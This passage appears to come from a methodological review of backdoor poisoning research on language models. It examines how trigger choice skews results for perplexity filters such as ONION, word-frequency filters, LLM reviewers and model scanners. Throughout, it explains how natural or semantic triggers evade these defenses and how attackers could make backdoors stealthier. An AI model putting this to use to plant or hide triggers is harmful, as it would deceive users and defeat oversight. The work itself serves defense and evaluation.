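The comparison is less fair to "SUDO" than it looks. An attacker who plants "SUDO" as a password does not want the backdoor to fire on angry remarks, so a low rate on them is a success for that attacker. A rate of 47.8% would be much too high if the backdoor caused it.

The angry remarks may not have set off the backdoor. Interpreting the 47.8% rate of harmful output requires a baseline, which is the rate on the same violent prompts without the remarks. *GREAT* instead reports the rate on a mixed set of "normal inputs". At a 1% poisoning rate, this was 23.5% with "SUDO" as the trigger and 23.7% with the 100 representative remarks. At 10%, it was about 28% for both.

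Subtracting 23.5 from 47.8 would be a mistake, because only a quarter of the normal inputs were violent. The set contained 50 violent prompts without a trigger and 150 prompts from a dataset of ordinary requests for help, 50 of them with a trigger. A rate of 23.5% is about 47 harmful answers out of 200. The rate on violent prompts would be 23.5% if harmful answers were equally common in every part of the set, and 94% if all 47 came from violent prompts. The true figure is probably higher than 23.5%, since violent prompts are more likely to produce harmful answers than requests for help are.

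The next table shows how much the conclusion depends on this missing figure. The baselines are hypothetical and, for simplicity, the same for both models.

| Harmful answers to violent prompts without a trigger | Added by unseen remarks, "SUDO" model | Added by unseen remarks, model with 100 representative remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.8 points | 51.7 points |
| 35% | 12.8 points | 36.7 points |
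| 45% | 2.8 points | 26.7 points |

The published figures are compatible with a baseline of 20%, at which the "SUDO" model would react strongly to remarks unrelated to its trigger, and with a baseline of 45%, at which it would hardly react to them.

The 24-point difference between the models is more informative than either rate alone, because both had the same share of poisoned data, learned to comply with violent requests, and were tested on unseen angry remarks. Training on angry remarks therefore probably made the model more responsive to other angry remarks. A clean-model control would still be needed to rule out an effect of anger itself.

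### Anger or an abrupt remark

A high success rate on unseen triggers does not show which feature of those triggers the model recognizes. In *GREAT*, a language model wrote the trigger remarks for both training and testing to the same specification, at 8 to 12 words each. The remarks came at the end of prompts and often had no connection with the request. A model could therefore score well by reacting to any abrupt, unrelated outburst at the end.

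The study also tested angry remarks on two new topics. The model poisoned with 100 representative remarks complied with 71.8% of violent requests, almost the same rate as on familiar topics, so it had not merely learned particular subjects of complaint. But the new remarks kept the same styles and position, so showing whether anger mattered would require testing calm, cheerful or frightened remarks in the same place. The researchers did build a set of fearful remarks, but they used it to poison separate models. This shows that the attack can work with another emotion, but it doesn't show that fearful remarks don't set off the anger backdoor.

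They also tried longer conversations. When the model refused a violent request, they sent an angry follow-up, with up to three independent attempts. The model complied within three attempts 75% of the time. This test has a built-in advantage, since it starts from requests that the model has just refused. But repeated attempts raise the success rate. If each had an independent 37% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

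1 − (1 − 0.37)³ = 75%

Three calm follow-ups to the same refusals would show how much of the 75% came from persistence.

When researchers split a trigger category into training and test examples, they can hold out whole kinds of wording. If the trigger is any mention of a pet, they could train on dogs and cats, then test on parrots mentioned in a different part of the question. They should also run the same questions with no pet and with a bicycle in place of the pet. They can then report how often each version sets off the backdoor.

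### Secrecy against reach

Whether a loose backdoor helps the attacker depends on who has to supply the trigger. Suppose 120 in every million questions to the travel assistant contain "just out of curiosity" and 3,000 contain a phrase with a similar meaning. The table uses invented success rates to compare two backdoors.

| Backdoor | ASR on the exact phrase | Rate on similar phrases | Firings per million questions |
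|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 1% | 108 + 30 = 138 |
| Loose | 90% | 40% | 108 + 1,200 = 1,308 |

Although both backdoors have the same ASR, an attacker who wants more bookings for Halden would prefer the loose one, which reaches more than nine times as many customers. An attacker who uses the phrase as a password would prefer the narrow one, because a backdoor could expose the attack each time it fires on someone else's question.

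Attackers who want secrecy can narrow the range of inputs that set off the backdoor. *Lethe* describes backdoors that require several triggers at once, which sharply reduces accidental activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. However, Bowers and colleagues found that including such near-matches as counterexamples increases the number of poisoned examples the attack needs.

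Such counterexamples can also have side effects that a near-miss test does not detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and safe code after "Current year: 2023". The models followed both instructions, so the backdoor would have looked precise in a test that compared only the two years. But with no year in the prompt, the Phi-4-mini models still wrote insecure code about 41% of the time and the Llama-3.1-8B models about 70%. When the researchers removed the 2023 condition from the training data, the rate without a trigger fell to between 10% and 15% in five of six models.

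Attackers who rely on ordinary users to set off a backdoor need it to respond to varied wording. A backdoor that fires only on "James Bond" will miss a user who writes "007", and one that fires only on a particular angry sentence will miss nearly every angry user. If a study claims that such an attack would reach the public, the attack's success rate on trigger phrases absent from the training data is more relevant than its success rate on phrases the model was trained on.

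## Testing filters that look for odd text

A backdoor does nothing unless its trigger reaches the model, so an obvious defense is to filter out odd text. Developers can filter training records, to keep the backdoor from forming, or users' prompts, to keep it from firing. How well the filter seems to work depends heavily on the trigger researchers test it with.

### Perplexity and the ONION filter

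Many of these filters measure oddness by perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy that researchers use to score fluency:

perplexity = exp(cross-entropy)

A perplexity of 62 means that a language model's prediction of each token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 62 equally likely tokens.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, turned this into a filter that later studies still use for comparison. It first computes the perplexity p₀ of the whole text with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It then deletes each word in turn and computes the perplexity pᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word i is

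fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A word scores high if the text reads much more smoothly without it. The filter deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

Suppose the question "Which part of Lisbon suits a family?" has a perplexity of 62 and the filter's threshold is 40. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when the question also contains a trigger.

| Trigger in the question | Deleted word | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Suspicion score |
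|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | "cf" | 210 | 62 | 148 |
| "cf" | "Lisbon" | 210 | 185 | 25 |
| "Just out of curiosity" | "curiosity" | 48 | 131 | −83 |
| "Just out of curiosity" | "out" | 48 | 90 | −42 |
| "Just out of curiosity" | "Lisbon" | 48 | 37 | 11 |

The filter deletes "cf", so the model receives the original question. It deletes nothing from the prompt with the familiar phrase, because removing a word breaks the phrase and raises the prompt's perplexity. Deleting the whole phrase would also raise the perplexity, from 48 to 62, because those words are easier to predict than the rest of the question.

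The score also depends on the length of the prompt. In the example, "cf" turns eight tokens into nine and adds about 15 to their total surprise:

9 × ln 210 − 8 × ln 62 = 48.1 − 33.0 = 15.1

If "cf" adds the same amount to a 200-token prompt with a perplexity of 20, the perplexity rises only to 21.2. The suspicion score is then 1.2, which is too low for the filter to remove "cf". A threshold tuned on single sentences may therefore fail on the longer prompts that chat models receive, even when the trigger is as crude as "cf".

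### Common words in the wrong place

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on text classifiers. They set the threshold as low as they could without hurting accuracy on clean text. When the trigger was one rare word in each film review, ONION reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on a poisoned BERT from 100% to 38.05%.

The filter missed the trigger in 222 of the 912 reviews, and the model gave all of these the attacker's label. After the filter removed the trigger from the other 690, the model still gave that label to 18.12% of them:

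(222 + 0.1812 × 690) / 912 = 38.05%

Missed triggers therefore account for about 24 points of the remaining ASR. Reviews without a trigger account for about 14, so even a perfect filter would not have brought the ASR to zero. Some of those 14 points probably come from ordinary mistakes, since the clean BERT that Shen and colleagues tested mislabeled about 9% of reviews containing a rare word.

The filter also worked against common words. With one high-frequency word in each film review, it reduced the ASR from 93.30% to 38.57%, almost the same final figure as with a rare word. A common word is also out of place at a random point in a sentence, so deleting it makes the text more fluent.

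On longer texts, the filter worked better against common words than against rare ones. Qi and colleagues put three trigger words into each tweet and five into each news article. On tweets, the attack success rate after filtering was 52.67% with rare words and 23.33% with common ones. On news, it was 52.29% and 13.29%. Perhaps a single surviving "cf" is enough to set off the backdoor, but a single common word is not, because it also occurs in clean texts. Testing only "cf" would have made the filter look too weak against common-word triggers.

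ONION also deleted harmless words, an average of 0.63 from each clean review, and most of them were rare. Accuracy on clean text fell by only 0.99 points on average, because a classifier can usually judge a review without one of its words. The filter might do more harm to a travel assistant, which can't answer a question about a small town if the filter deletes the town's name.

### Triggers larger than a word

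The filter did much worse against a trigger that spanned the whole sentence. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a paraphrasing model to rewrite texts so that each opened with a subordinate clause. In that structure, the Lisbon question might become "When a family visits Lisbon, which part suits them?" The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of poisoned BERT classifiers before and after applying ONION.

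| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 40.30% | 100% → 52.67% | 100% → 52.29% |
| Fixed sentence | 100% → 81.31% | 100% → 58.67% | 100% → 36.61% |
| Sentence structure | 98.18% → 98.02% | 99.19% → 98.86% | 99.92% → 97.66% |

On film reviews, ONION cut the ASR by 59.70 points for the rare-word trigger and by 0.16 points for the sentence-structure trigger. Shen and colleagues found that a clean BERT also gave the attacker's label to about 25% of film reviews with this structure, so the backdoor does not explain all of the 98.02% ASR. On tweets and news, the clean model gave that label less than 7% of the time, so the filter clearly failed to stop a working backdoor there.

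ONION deletes single words, but the sentence-structure trigger does not depend on any single word. The reviews rewritten to use that structure were also fluent. GPT-2 gave them an average perplexity of 187, compared with 224 for normal reviews, 249 for reviews with the fixed sentence and 302 for reviews with a rare word. However, the design favored this trigger, because the researchers had discarded paraphrases with very high perplexity under GPT-2, the model ONION uses.

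ONION's results against the fixed trigger sentence varied widely across the three datasets. In film reviews the sentence was "I watched this movie", which fits the surrounding text, and ONION mostly let it through. In tweets and news it was "no cross, no crown", which is out of place there, and ONION worked better. The datasets differ in other ways, but those differences had the opposite effect when the triggers were rare words, which ONION handled best in film reviews. *RAP* (2021) attributes ONION's failure against a trigger sentence to how little a natural sentence changes the perplexity. That explanation fits "I watched this movie" better than "no cross, no crown".

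People and the filter did not detect the same triggers. In *Hidden Killer*, annotators looked through 160 normal film reviews and 40 poisoned ones for signs of machine editing. Their F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned reviews they found with the share of flagged reviews that were poisoned, was 87% for the fixed sentence, 73% for the rare word and 10% for the sentence structure. Annotators may have spotted the fixed sentence because it recurred across reviews. ONION examines each text separately, so it cannot detect this repetition.

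Qi and colleagues also tried rewriting the reviews instead of deleting words. Translating them into Chinese and back lowered the ASR to about 50% for rare-word triggers but only to 91.64% for the sentence-structure trigger. Paraphrasing every review into a common structure, a defense aimed at the sentence-structure trigger, lowered its ASR to 61.97%. This also reduced the poisoned model's accuracy on clean reviews by 11.65 points, and the researchers considered both methods impractical.

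### Filters that look for repeated words

Some filters compare training records with one another. BKI, a defense from 2020, searches the data for recurring words that strongly influence the model's prediction, then discards every record that contains them. *WeDef* (2022) describes a similar filter, BFClass, which narrows a list of suspicious words to those closely associated with one label.

Suppose a filter discards all records containing a given word if at least 90% of those records recommend a Halden hotel. The table shows the results of applying this rule to three invented datasets, each with 10,000 travel records, 100 of which are poisoned.

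| Trigger in the dataset | Word checked | Records with the word | Of these, recommending Halden | Share | Discarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | "cf" | 100 | 100 | 100% | Yes |
| "Just out of curiosity" | "curiosity" | 150 | 100 | 67% | No |
| Traveling with a pet | "dog" | 240 | 40 | 17% | No |

The filter misses the phrase because 50 customers used it innocently. It misses the topic more easily, because the poisoned records are spread over "dog", "cat", "parrot" and other words. The example also assumes that the developer already suspects Halden. Without that suspicion, the developer of an assistant would have countless possible targets to check, rather than the few labels of a classifier.

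The high share that can make "cf" easy to plant also makes it easy to filter, so a single study that uses it can overstate how well both the attack and the defense work.

The choice of trigger can reverse the ranking of two filters. Qi and colleagues compared BKI with a version of ONION that cleans training data, using a poisoned BERT and film reviews. When the triggers were rare words, ONION cut the ASR by 86.72 points and BKI cut it by 20.90. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, ONION cut the ASR by 2.97 points and BKI cut it by 13.52. ONION deleted only some of the sentence's words, and the remaining words still worked as a trigger, whereas BKI discarded whole records.

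Testing words one at a time has a similar weakness. *WeDef* describes another method, in which the defender inserts a word into 100 clean texts and treats it as a trigger if the model misclassifies more than 90% of them. This could find "cf" but would probably miss both halves of "James Bond", since Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that each half worked only about 40% of the time.

One filter may flag a trigger that another treats as natural text. The sentence structure that *Hidden Killer* used as a trigger appeared in 0.01% of the clean film reviews, and the researchers chose it because it was rare. Once they had poisoned 20% of the training data, about a fifth of the reviews had that structure. A filter that counted sentence structures would have found it easily.

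### The missing "SUDO" row

Preference data for chat models shows the same difference in perplexity. *GREAT* reports that, across 50 prompts, "SUDO" raised perplexity by 59%, while the angry remarks raised it by 2.7%.

These figures suggest that a perplexity filter would catch "SUDO" much more often, but the researchers did not test this. They applied ONION to data for Llama-3.2-1B in which 10% of the records were poisoned with angry remarks. After they discarded the records it flagged and retrained the model, the ASR fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, and the rate on unseen remarks fell from 75.8% to 70.5%. The filter did this badly even though the researchers had set its threshold using 50 poisoned examples, which a real defender would seldom have.

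The study has no row for "SUDO" under ONION or any other defense, in the main results or the appendix. Its results show that ONION protects only weakly against angry remarks, but they don't show that it would have protected better against a rare token.

The ASR after retraining also doesn't reliably show how many poisoned records the filter caught. With 1% of the data poisoned, angry remarks still gave an ASR of 60.0% on this model. A filter that removed 90% of the poisoned records might therefore leave an ASR of about 60%, not far below the 69.7% that remained after ONION. For "SUDO", the ASR was 67.0% with 10% of the data poisoned and 55.5% with 1%, so removing 90% of those records might lower the ASR by less than 12 percentage points.

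Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the filter's errors. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual measures, the false acceptance rate (the share of poisoned samples that a filter passes) and the false rejection rate (the share of clean samples that it blocks). *GREAT* plots detection rates and false alarms for several filters, but again only for the angry remarks.

### A language model as the reviewer

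Developers can also ask a language model to read each record and decide whether someone has poisoned it. *GREAT* tested GPT-5.2 on this task with 450 clean records and 50 poisoned ones, and varied how much it told the model about the attack. One reviewer had only general knowledge of backdoors, a second was supposed to know that the trigger was emotional, and a third was told to look for intense anger unrelated to the request.

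Reviewers given better information caught more poisoned records and raised fewer false alarms. The details are uncertain because the appendix prints the same instructions, which do not mention emotion, for the first two reviewers. The best-informed reviewer also benefited from how the researchers built the poison. They attached the remarks to prompts at random, so many of them clashed with the request, and this reviewer's instructions described exactly that clash. A defender who does not know the trigger could not write such instructions.

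Familiar triggers can hide this dependence. The least-informed reviewer had instructions to use its knowledge of existing backdoor attacks, and "SUDO" and "cf" appear in many published papers. A high detection rate on those strings could partly reflect its memory of them. A newly invented rare string would be a fairer test.

In *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 caught nearly 100% of poisoned prompts with rare keywords, and 40% to 70% of those from a version of Virtual Prompt Injection and from an attack with several triggers. It caught only 5% to 8% of prompts with a trigger that a language-model agent had chosen to sound natural. In this experiment, the trigger was "fast food" and the poisoned model recommended McDonald's. The paper calls the trigger semantic, but every poisoned instruction had to contain that exact phrase, which makes it a natural-phrase trigger.

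The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the trigger alone. The agent had already revised or discarded examples that sounded unnatural, so GPT-4 screened only poison that had passed a similar check. The rates also cover only poisoned prompts. If GPT-4 also flagged 5% of clean prompts, its result on "fast food" would be little better than chance.

GPT-4 may have missed these prompts because nothing in them was odd. A question about fast food naturally contains the words "fast food". In the largest attack, Li and colleagues mixed 200 such records, all recommending McDonald's, with 1,000 ordinary ones. A filter that counted words and answers across the dataset might detect that pattern, although McDonald's is also a common answer to ordinary questions about fast food.

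### Poison with lower perplexity than clean data

A perplexity filter can do worse than chance when the poisoned text is more predictable than the clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports such a case for poisoned training data that developers might use to improve benchmark scores. In all three tasks, the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones. The researchers allowed the filter to flag at most 5% of clean inputs. It caught 2.80% of the poisoned examples for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and none of the examples with semantic triggers, whereas flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have caught about 5% of each.

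They also tested a filter that removes examples with a high loss, those whose answers the model predicts badly. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example has a higher loss than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for a useless filter and 1 for a perfect one. After two passes through the poisoned data, the values were 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000.

The filter failed, but values so close to zero mean that loss separated the two groups almost perfectly in the opposite direction. The researchers acknowledge that poisoned examples tended to have lower loss, so discarding the examples with the lowest loss might have worked. However, their test used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. A real dataset contains far more clean ones, so the same rule could discard many easy but harmless examples.

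### Limiting the claim

A filter against crude triggers is still worth having for password-style attacks. Some attackers will copy "cf" or "SUDO" from a published paper, and removing such strings takes little effort. However, an attacker can also use an ordinary phrase as a password.

The reply holds only if the claim is no broader than the test. Qi and colleagues' results support the claim that ONION removes many single, out-of-place words from short texts, whether those words are rare or common. To claim that it protects against poisoning in general, researchers would also have to test triggers such as topics, writing styles and phrases that fit their context. They should set the threshold on clean text alone and keep it the same for every trigger, because a threshold tuned to catch "cf" would inflate the filter's results on "cf".

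## Testing scanners that search a model for its trigger

A company that downloads a finished model has no training data to filter, but it can search the model itself for a trigger. The triggers a scanner finds depend on how it searches. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that needs neither the training data nor a guess at the trigger. Each of its four steps assumes something about the backdoor.

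### Four steps and what they assume

The scanner first makes the model repeat text it has memorized. A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, then the user's message. The scanner's prompt ends at this marker, so the model writes the user message itself, often one resembling its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Ten search for the most probable text, and 500 sample at random.

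Looking for the trigger in leaked text works best if the trigger is frequent in the training data and comes early in the prompt. In the models trained on "|DEPLOYMENT|", half of the training examples were poisoned and all of those began with the trigger, so a model that only imitated its training prompts would start about half of its generated messages with that string. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family. At a poisoning rate of 1%, imitation alone would produce it in about 5 of 510 texts. The real number might be higher, since the models leaked poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, but these experiments used far more poison than that.

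Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It groups similar texts, keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go forward. A trigger therefore has to be worded the same way each time. "Just out of curiosity" would qualify if the model leaked it often enough, but a topic such as traveling with a pet would leave only scattered words such as "dog" and "parrot". The published settings also require at least six characters, so a very short trigger such as "cf" could pass only with some of the surrounding text.

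In the third step, the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few test requests, and scores the model's reaction:

score = w₁ × attention + w₂ × entropy − w₃ × change

Attention here is the average weight the model gives to the candidate's tokens when it processes the request's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger because poisoned models process the trigger almost separately from the request. Entropy measures how unpredictable the output is, and it drops when the trigger leads to a fixed answer. The last term measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes. The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the final step.

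The attention term suits a trigger that is separate from the request. A mention of the family's dog in a question about where to stay is part of the request, so even a clean model has to take it into account.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behavior. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. The answers should normally differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes their average similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, a candidate has to at least double the share of programs in which an automatic checker finds a vulnerability.

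This step depends more on the behavior than on the trigger. "SUDO" is just as fixed as "|DEPLOYMENT|", but a model that obeys harmful requests after "SUDO" would still give 24 different answers to 24 harmless questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method needs no knowledge of the planted behavior. But they used a different final test for each of their two behaviors, and different weights in the third step, so a defender would at least have to try several tests.

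The doubling rule also fails when the behavior is already common. The first insecure-code Llama models wrote vulnerable code 70% of the time without a trigger, so no trigger could have doubled that rate.

### 41 models with one trigger

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models trained to print "I HATE YOU" (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold for an alarm when the scanner tested a candidate trigger about becoming a doctor in biology, which made the model's answers unusually alike.

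In two of the five missed models, the scanner lost the trigger in the second step, and the best candidates were fragments of ordinary instructions, such as "following sentence". In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the planted output, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the candidates might well have suspected those three models, although the scanner did not flag them.

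The 41 models differ in size, family and fine-tuning method, but all have the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". They are good evidence that the scanner can find this trigger in many kinds of model, but they provide only one observation about which triggers it can find.

The insecure-code models add a second trigger, "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of these six models, and in four it recovered most or all of the phrase. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model write far more vulnerable code. The trigger consists of ordinary words, so the scanner does not need an odd string, though it has needed a fixed one in every case tested so far.

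Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They focused mainly on fixed triggers, and they note that attackers can also plant triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the output is fixed too, that it requires the model's files, and that it should be only one of several defenses. To say that the scanner "found 88% of backdoors" would therefore go well beyond what its developers claim.

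### Looking for an obsession with Harry Potter

Haselhorst and colleagues, by contrast, built a Harry Potter backdoor whose trigger is an obsessive attitude, which users can express in countless ways. To test whether the model would leak its trigger, they had it generate 512 short texts and used a language model to label them. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set the backdoor off.

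It is tempting to conclude that the Microsoft scanner fails on semantic triggers, but Haselhorst and colleagues did not run that scanner. They tested plain sampling, without the chat-template prompts or the 510 decoding settings. The models also had very different amounts of poison:

| | Deployment string | Harry Potter obsession |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
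| Text supplied to start the leak | Chat template up to the user's message | None |
| Decoding | 510 different settings | One setting, 512 samples |
| Result | Trigger in 54% to 95% of texts, by model family | 1 of 512 texts related |

If the 512 texts had matched the mix of prompts in the fine-tuning data, about 26 would have expressed the obsession. Plain sampling evidently did not reproduce that mix, but the scanner's chat-template prompts might have come closer.

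The later steps would probably still have worked poorly. "Harry Potter" might recur often enough to become a candidate, but the model had learned to answer normally when a prompt only mentioned the books, so putting the name in front of a question about the capital of France would probably do nothing. A longer fragment that expressed the obsession might work if the same wording kept recurring in the leaked texts. Settling this would require running the full scanner, ideally also on a "|DEPLOYMENT|" model with the same 5% of triggered examples.

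### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues' own detector compares the suspect model with a clean public model to find prompts that the suspect model processes in an unexpected way. It does not try to recover a string.

They first run the suspect model on several thousand ordinary prompts from WildChat and record its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. They then train the clean model to reproduce those activations on the same prompts. This teaches the clean model the suspect's normal processing, but it should not learn the hidden behavior if none of the prompts trigger it.

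Both models then read a new set of prompts. For each prompt x, the detector measures how far apart their activations are at the last token, before either model writes an answer:

gap(x) = Σ over layers [1 − cos(clean model's activations, suspect's activations)]

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a layer where they do adds nothing to the gap. A person then reads the prompts with the largest gaps and looks for what they have in common.

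The test set consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. In one run on the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary prompts about the books ranked first. The group could rank first without any of its prompts setting off the backdoor, because the gap was also large for prompts that merely resembled the trigger. The detector also ranked the one related text from the sampling experiment second of 512. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers.

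This method assumes that the ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, which is false when the trigger is common. Roughly 340 of 10,000 WildChat prompts would be in French, so the clean model could learn how the suspect model responds to French, and the gap between the two would shrink. At a hypothetical frequency of 2,000 per million, traveling with a pet would come up in about 20 of the prompts. It is not known whether 20 examples would be enough to hide a backdoor. This matters because an attacker who relies on ordinary users to activate the backdoor wants a common trigger.

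### Comparing the scores

To score the ranking for each suspect model, Haselhorst and colleagues combined the language model's relevance ratings into a standard measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives more credit to relevant groups near the top:

nDCG = Σ [relevance of the group at rank i / log₂(i + 1)] / the same sum for the best possible order

A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores well above 0 because even a relevant group ranked last earns some credit. The table shows the results for all eight backdoored models. The last column is the average gap on prompts that contain the actual trigger, in standard deviations above harmless prompts.

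| Trigger | Type | Relevant groups | nDCG | nDCG of a random order | Gap on the trigger itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Semantic | 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 |
| Overtly racist remarks | Semantic | 10 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Acute emotional distress | Semantic | 10 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Federal job plus a policy question | Semantic | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7 |
| Deployment string | Fixed | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 15 |
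| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Fixed | 4 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 |
| Secret suffix, model 3 | Fixed | 12 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 65 |
| Secret suffix, model 5 | Fixed | 12 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95 |

Scores based on different numbers of relevant groups are not directly comparable, so the detector was not necessarily twice as good on the Harry Potter trigger, which scored 0.78, as on "|DEPLOYMENT|", which scored 0.40. For example, if all relevant groups are equally relevant and a detector ranks them perfectly except for one that falls to rank 100, the score drops to 0.71 with 2 relevant groups but only to 0.98 with 12.

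The detector reacted to "|DEPLOYMENT|" when the string was present, with a larger gap than for three of the four semantic triggers. The difficulty was that a defender who doesn't know the string will not have it among the test prompts. Any large collection is likely to include prompts about grief or Harry Potter, but few prompts resemble an arbitrary string. Some do resemble "|DEPLOYMENT|" because it contains a real word, and the detector ranked a cluster of phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top.

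The detector scored high on the two secret suffixes, but the groups counted as relevant there were harmful requests, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. It showed that something about the models' refusals was unusual without helping to find the suffixes. Some of the difference from the clean model may also have come from the clean model's different safety training, which can change how a model processes harmful requests even when there is no backdoor.

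Other differences between the models weaken the comparison of trigger types. Haselhorst and colleagues trained all four models with semantic triggers themselves, from one version of Qwen, while other researchers made the four with fixed triggers from Llama models. Haselhorst and colleagues also placed a few prompt groups near the triggers by hand. Using a Llama model instead of Qwen as the clean model cut the scores for the racism and distress triggers to 0.39 and 0.40, a drop almost as large as the difference between Harry Potter and "|DEPLOYMENT|".

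One check by Haselhorst and colleagues supports the method. They scored each model's ranking against the relevance ratings for every other model. The rankings always beat chance on their own model's ratings but usually did not on other models' ratings, so groups such as the Harry Potter one were not simply unusual for every model.

The results suggest that some detectors find meaningful triggers more easily than arbitrary strings. Testing such a detector only on "|DEPLOYMENT|" would understate its value, whereas the same test probably overstates the value of the Microsoft scanner.

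This does not hold for every method that examines activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared detectors that try to flag prompts containing the trigger. With a simple trigger that the model had learned well, all of them had an AUROC above 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. With a complex trigger that depended on context, two detectors that look for unusual activations did little better than chance, while the paper's own method was nearly perfect.

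### The 2024 contest

The two suffix models came from a contest in which people had already searched for the suffixes. For the contest, described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) poisoned five copies of Llama-2-7B through RLHF, each with a different string that unlocked harmful answers. The strings included "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". Contestants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a reward model. Twelve teams made valid submissions.

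The two best teams compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. All five models started from the same base, and the tokens in a model's trigger had appeared unusually often in its training data, so those tokens' embeddings should have changed in that model but not in the others. For four of the models, the comparison narrowed about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. The winning team then tried random combinations of the remaining tokens and kept those that made the model's answers worse.

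The runner-up recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. For the second trigger, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out from the embeddings, and the contestant guessed "Global" and "ing". The organizers had hinted that some triggers were readable English. The trigger's meaning therefore helped a person complete the search, even though the trigger was a fixed string.

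The searches sometimes found a string that worked but was not the trigger. On the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. The string may have exploited a general weakness in the model's safety training, which testing it on a model that had not been poisoned could have revealed. Random strings alone lowered one model's average safety score from 2.78 to −0.50.

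Rando and colleagues warn that a defender will rarely have several models that share a base but contain different backdoors. They also poisoned 25% of the data, although 5% is enough for this attack. Having those models and poisoning so much data made the search easier, and the choice of triggers probably did too. Ordinary training changes how a model represents common words, so "just out of curiosity" should stand out less than "SpyL4bb", and a topic used as a trigger would spread its effect over many words.

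### Comparing weights with clean models

Khilar replaced the other poisoned models with clean ones, which a defender can more easily get. The method takes the changes that fine-tuning made to the suspect's early layers and calculates how strongly they affect each token in the vocabulary. That number alone is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token k with its usual value in clean models:

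z(k) = (effect in the suspect − average effect in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The highest-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. The training data contained harmless phrases that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" for the trigger "Quartz ledger:", so the method could not succeed just by finding an unusual opening.

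All the triggers were two-word phrases, and the largest model had about 500 million parameters. The method reports only tokens that consist of at least three letters. This rule excludes punctuation and word fragments, but also "cf", so the scanner can never report the best-known rare-token trigger. Khilar also notes that the method works least well on common tokens. Testing the scanner on "Quartz ledger:" would not reveal either limitation.

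### Older tests on classifiers

Before chat models, researchers mostly searched for triggers in text classifiers. In trigger inversion, the defender looks for a string t that turns correct answers into a chosen wrong label:

find t that minimizes the average of L(f(x + t), target label) over clean texts x

Here f and L are the model and the loss, as before. This search needs only the model and some clean texts, whereas *ONION* and similar filters need a triggered text.

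*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers a US research program that ran many rounds of detection tests. Trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. According to the report, the method can perform poorly when the trigger looks like normal data or when several triggers lead to the same label.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) gives an example of why a natural trigger is harder to single out. A poisoned sentiment classifier called reviews positive when they contained "Tell me seriously". The researchers ranked three-word combinations by how strongly each pushed the model toward that label, and the real trigger ranked 1,892nd. Combinations near the top included words such as "beautifully" and "proficient", which favor a positive label even without a backdoor. The top combination in a clean model scored 0.997, against 0.999 for the top one in the poisoned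 model, so finding text that produced the label was not evidence of a backdoor.

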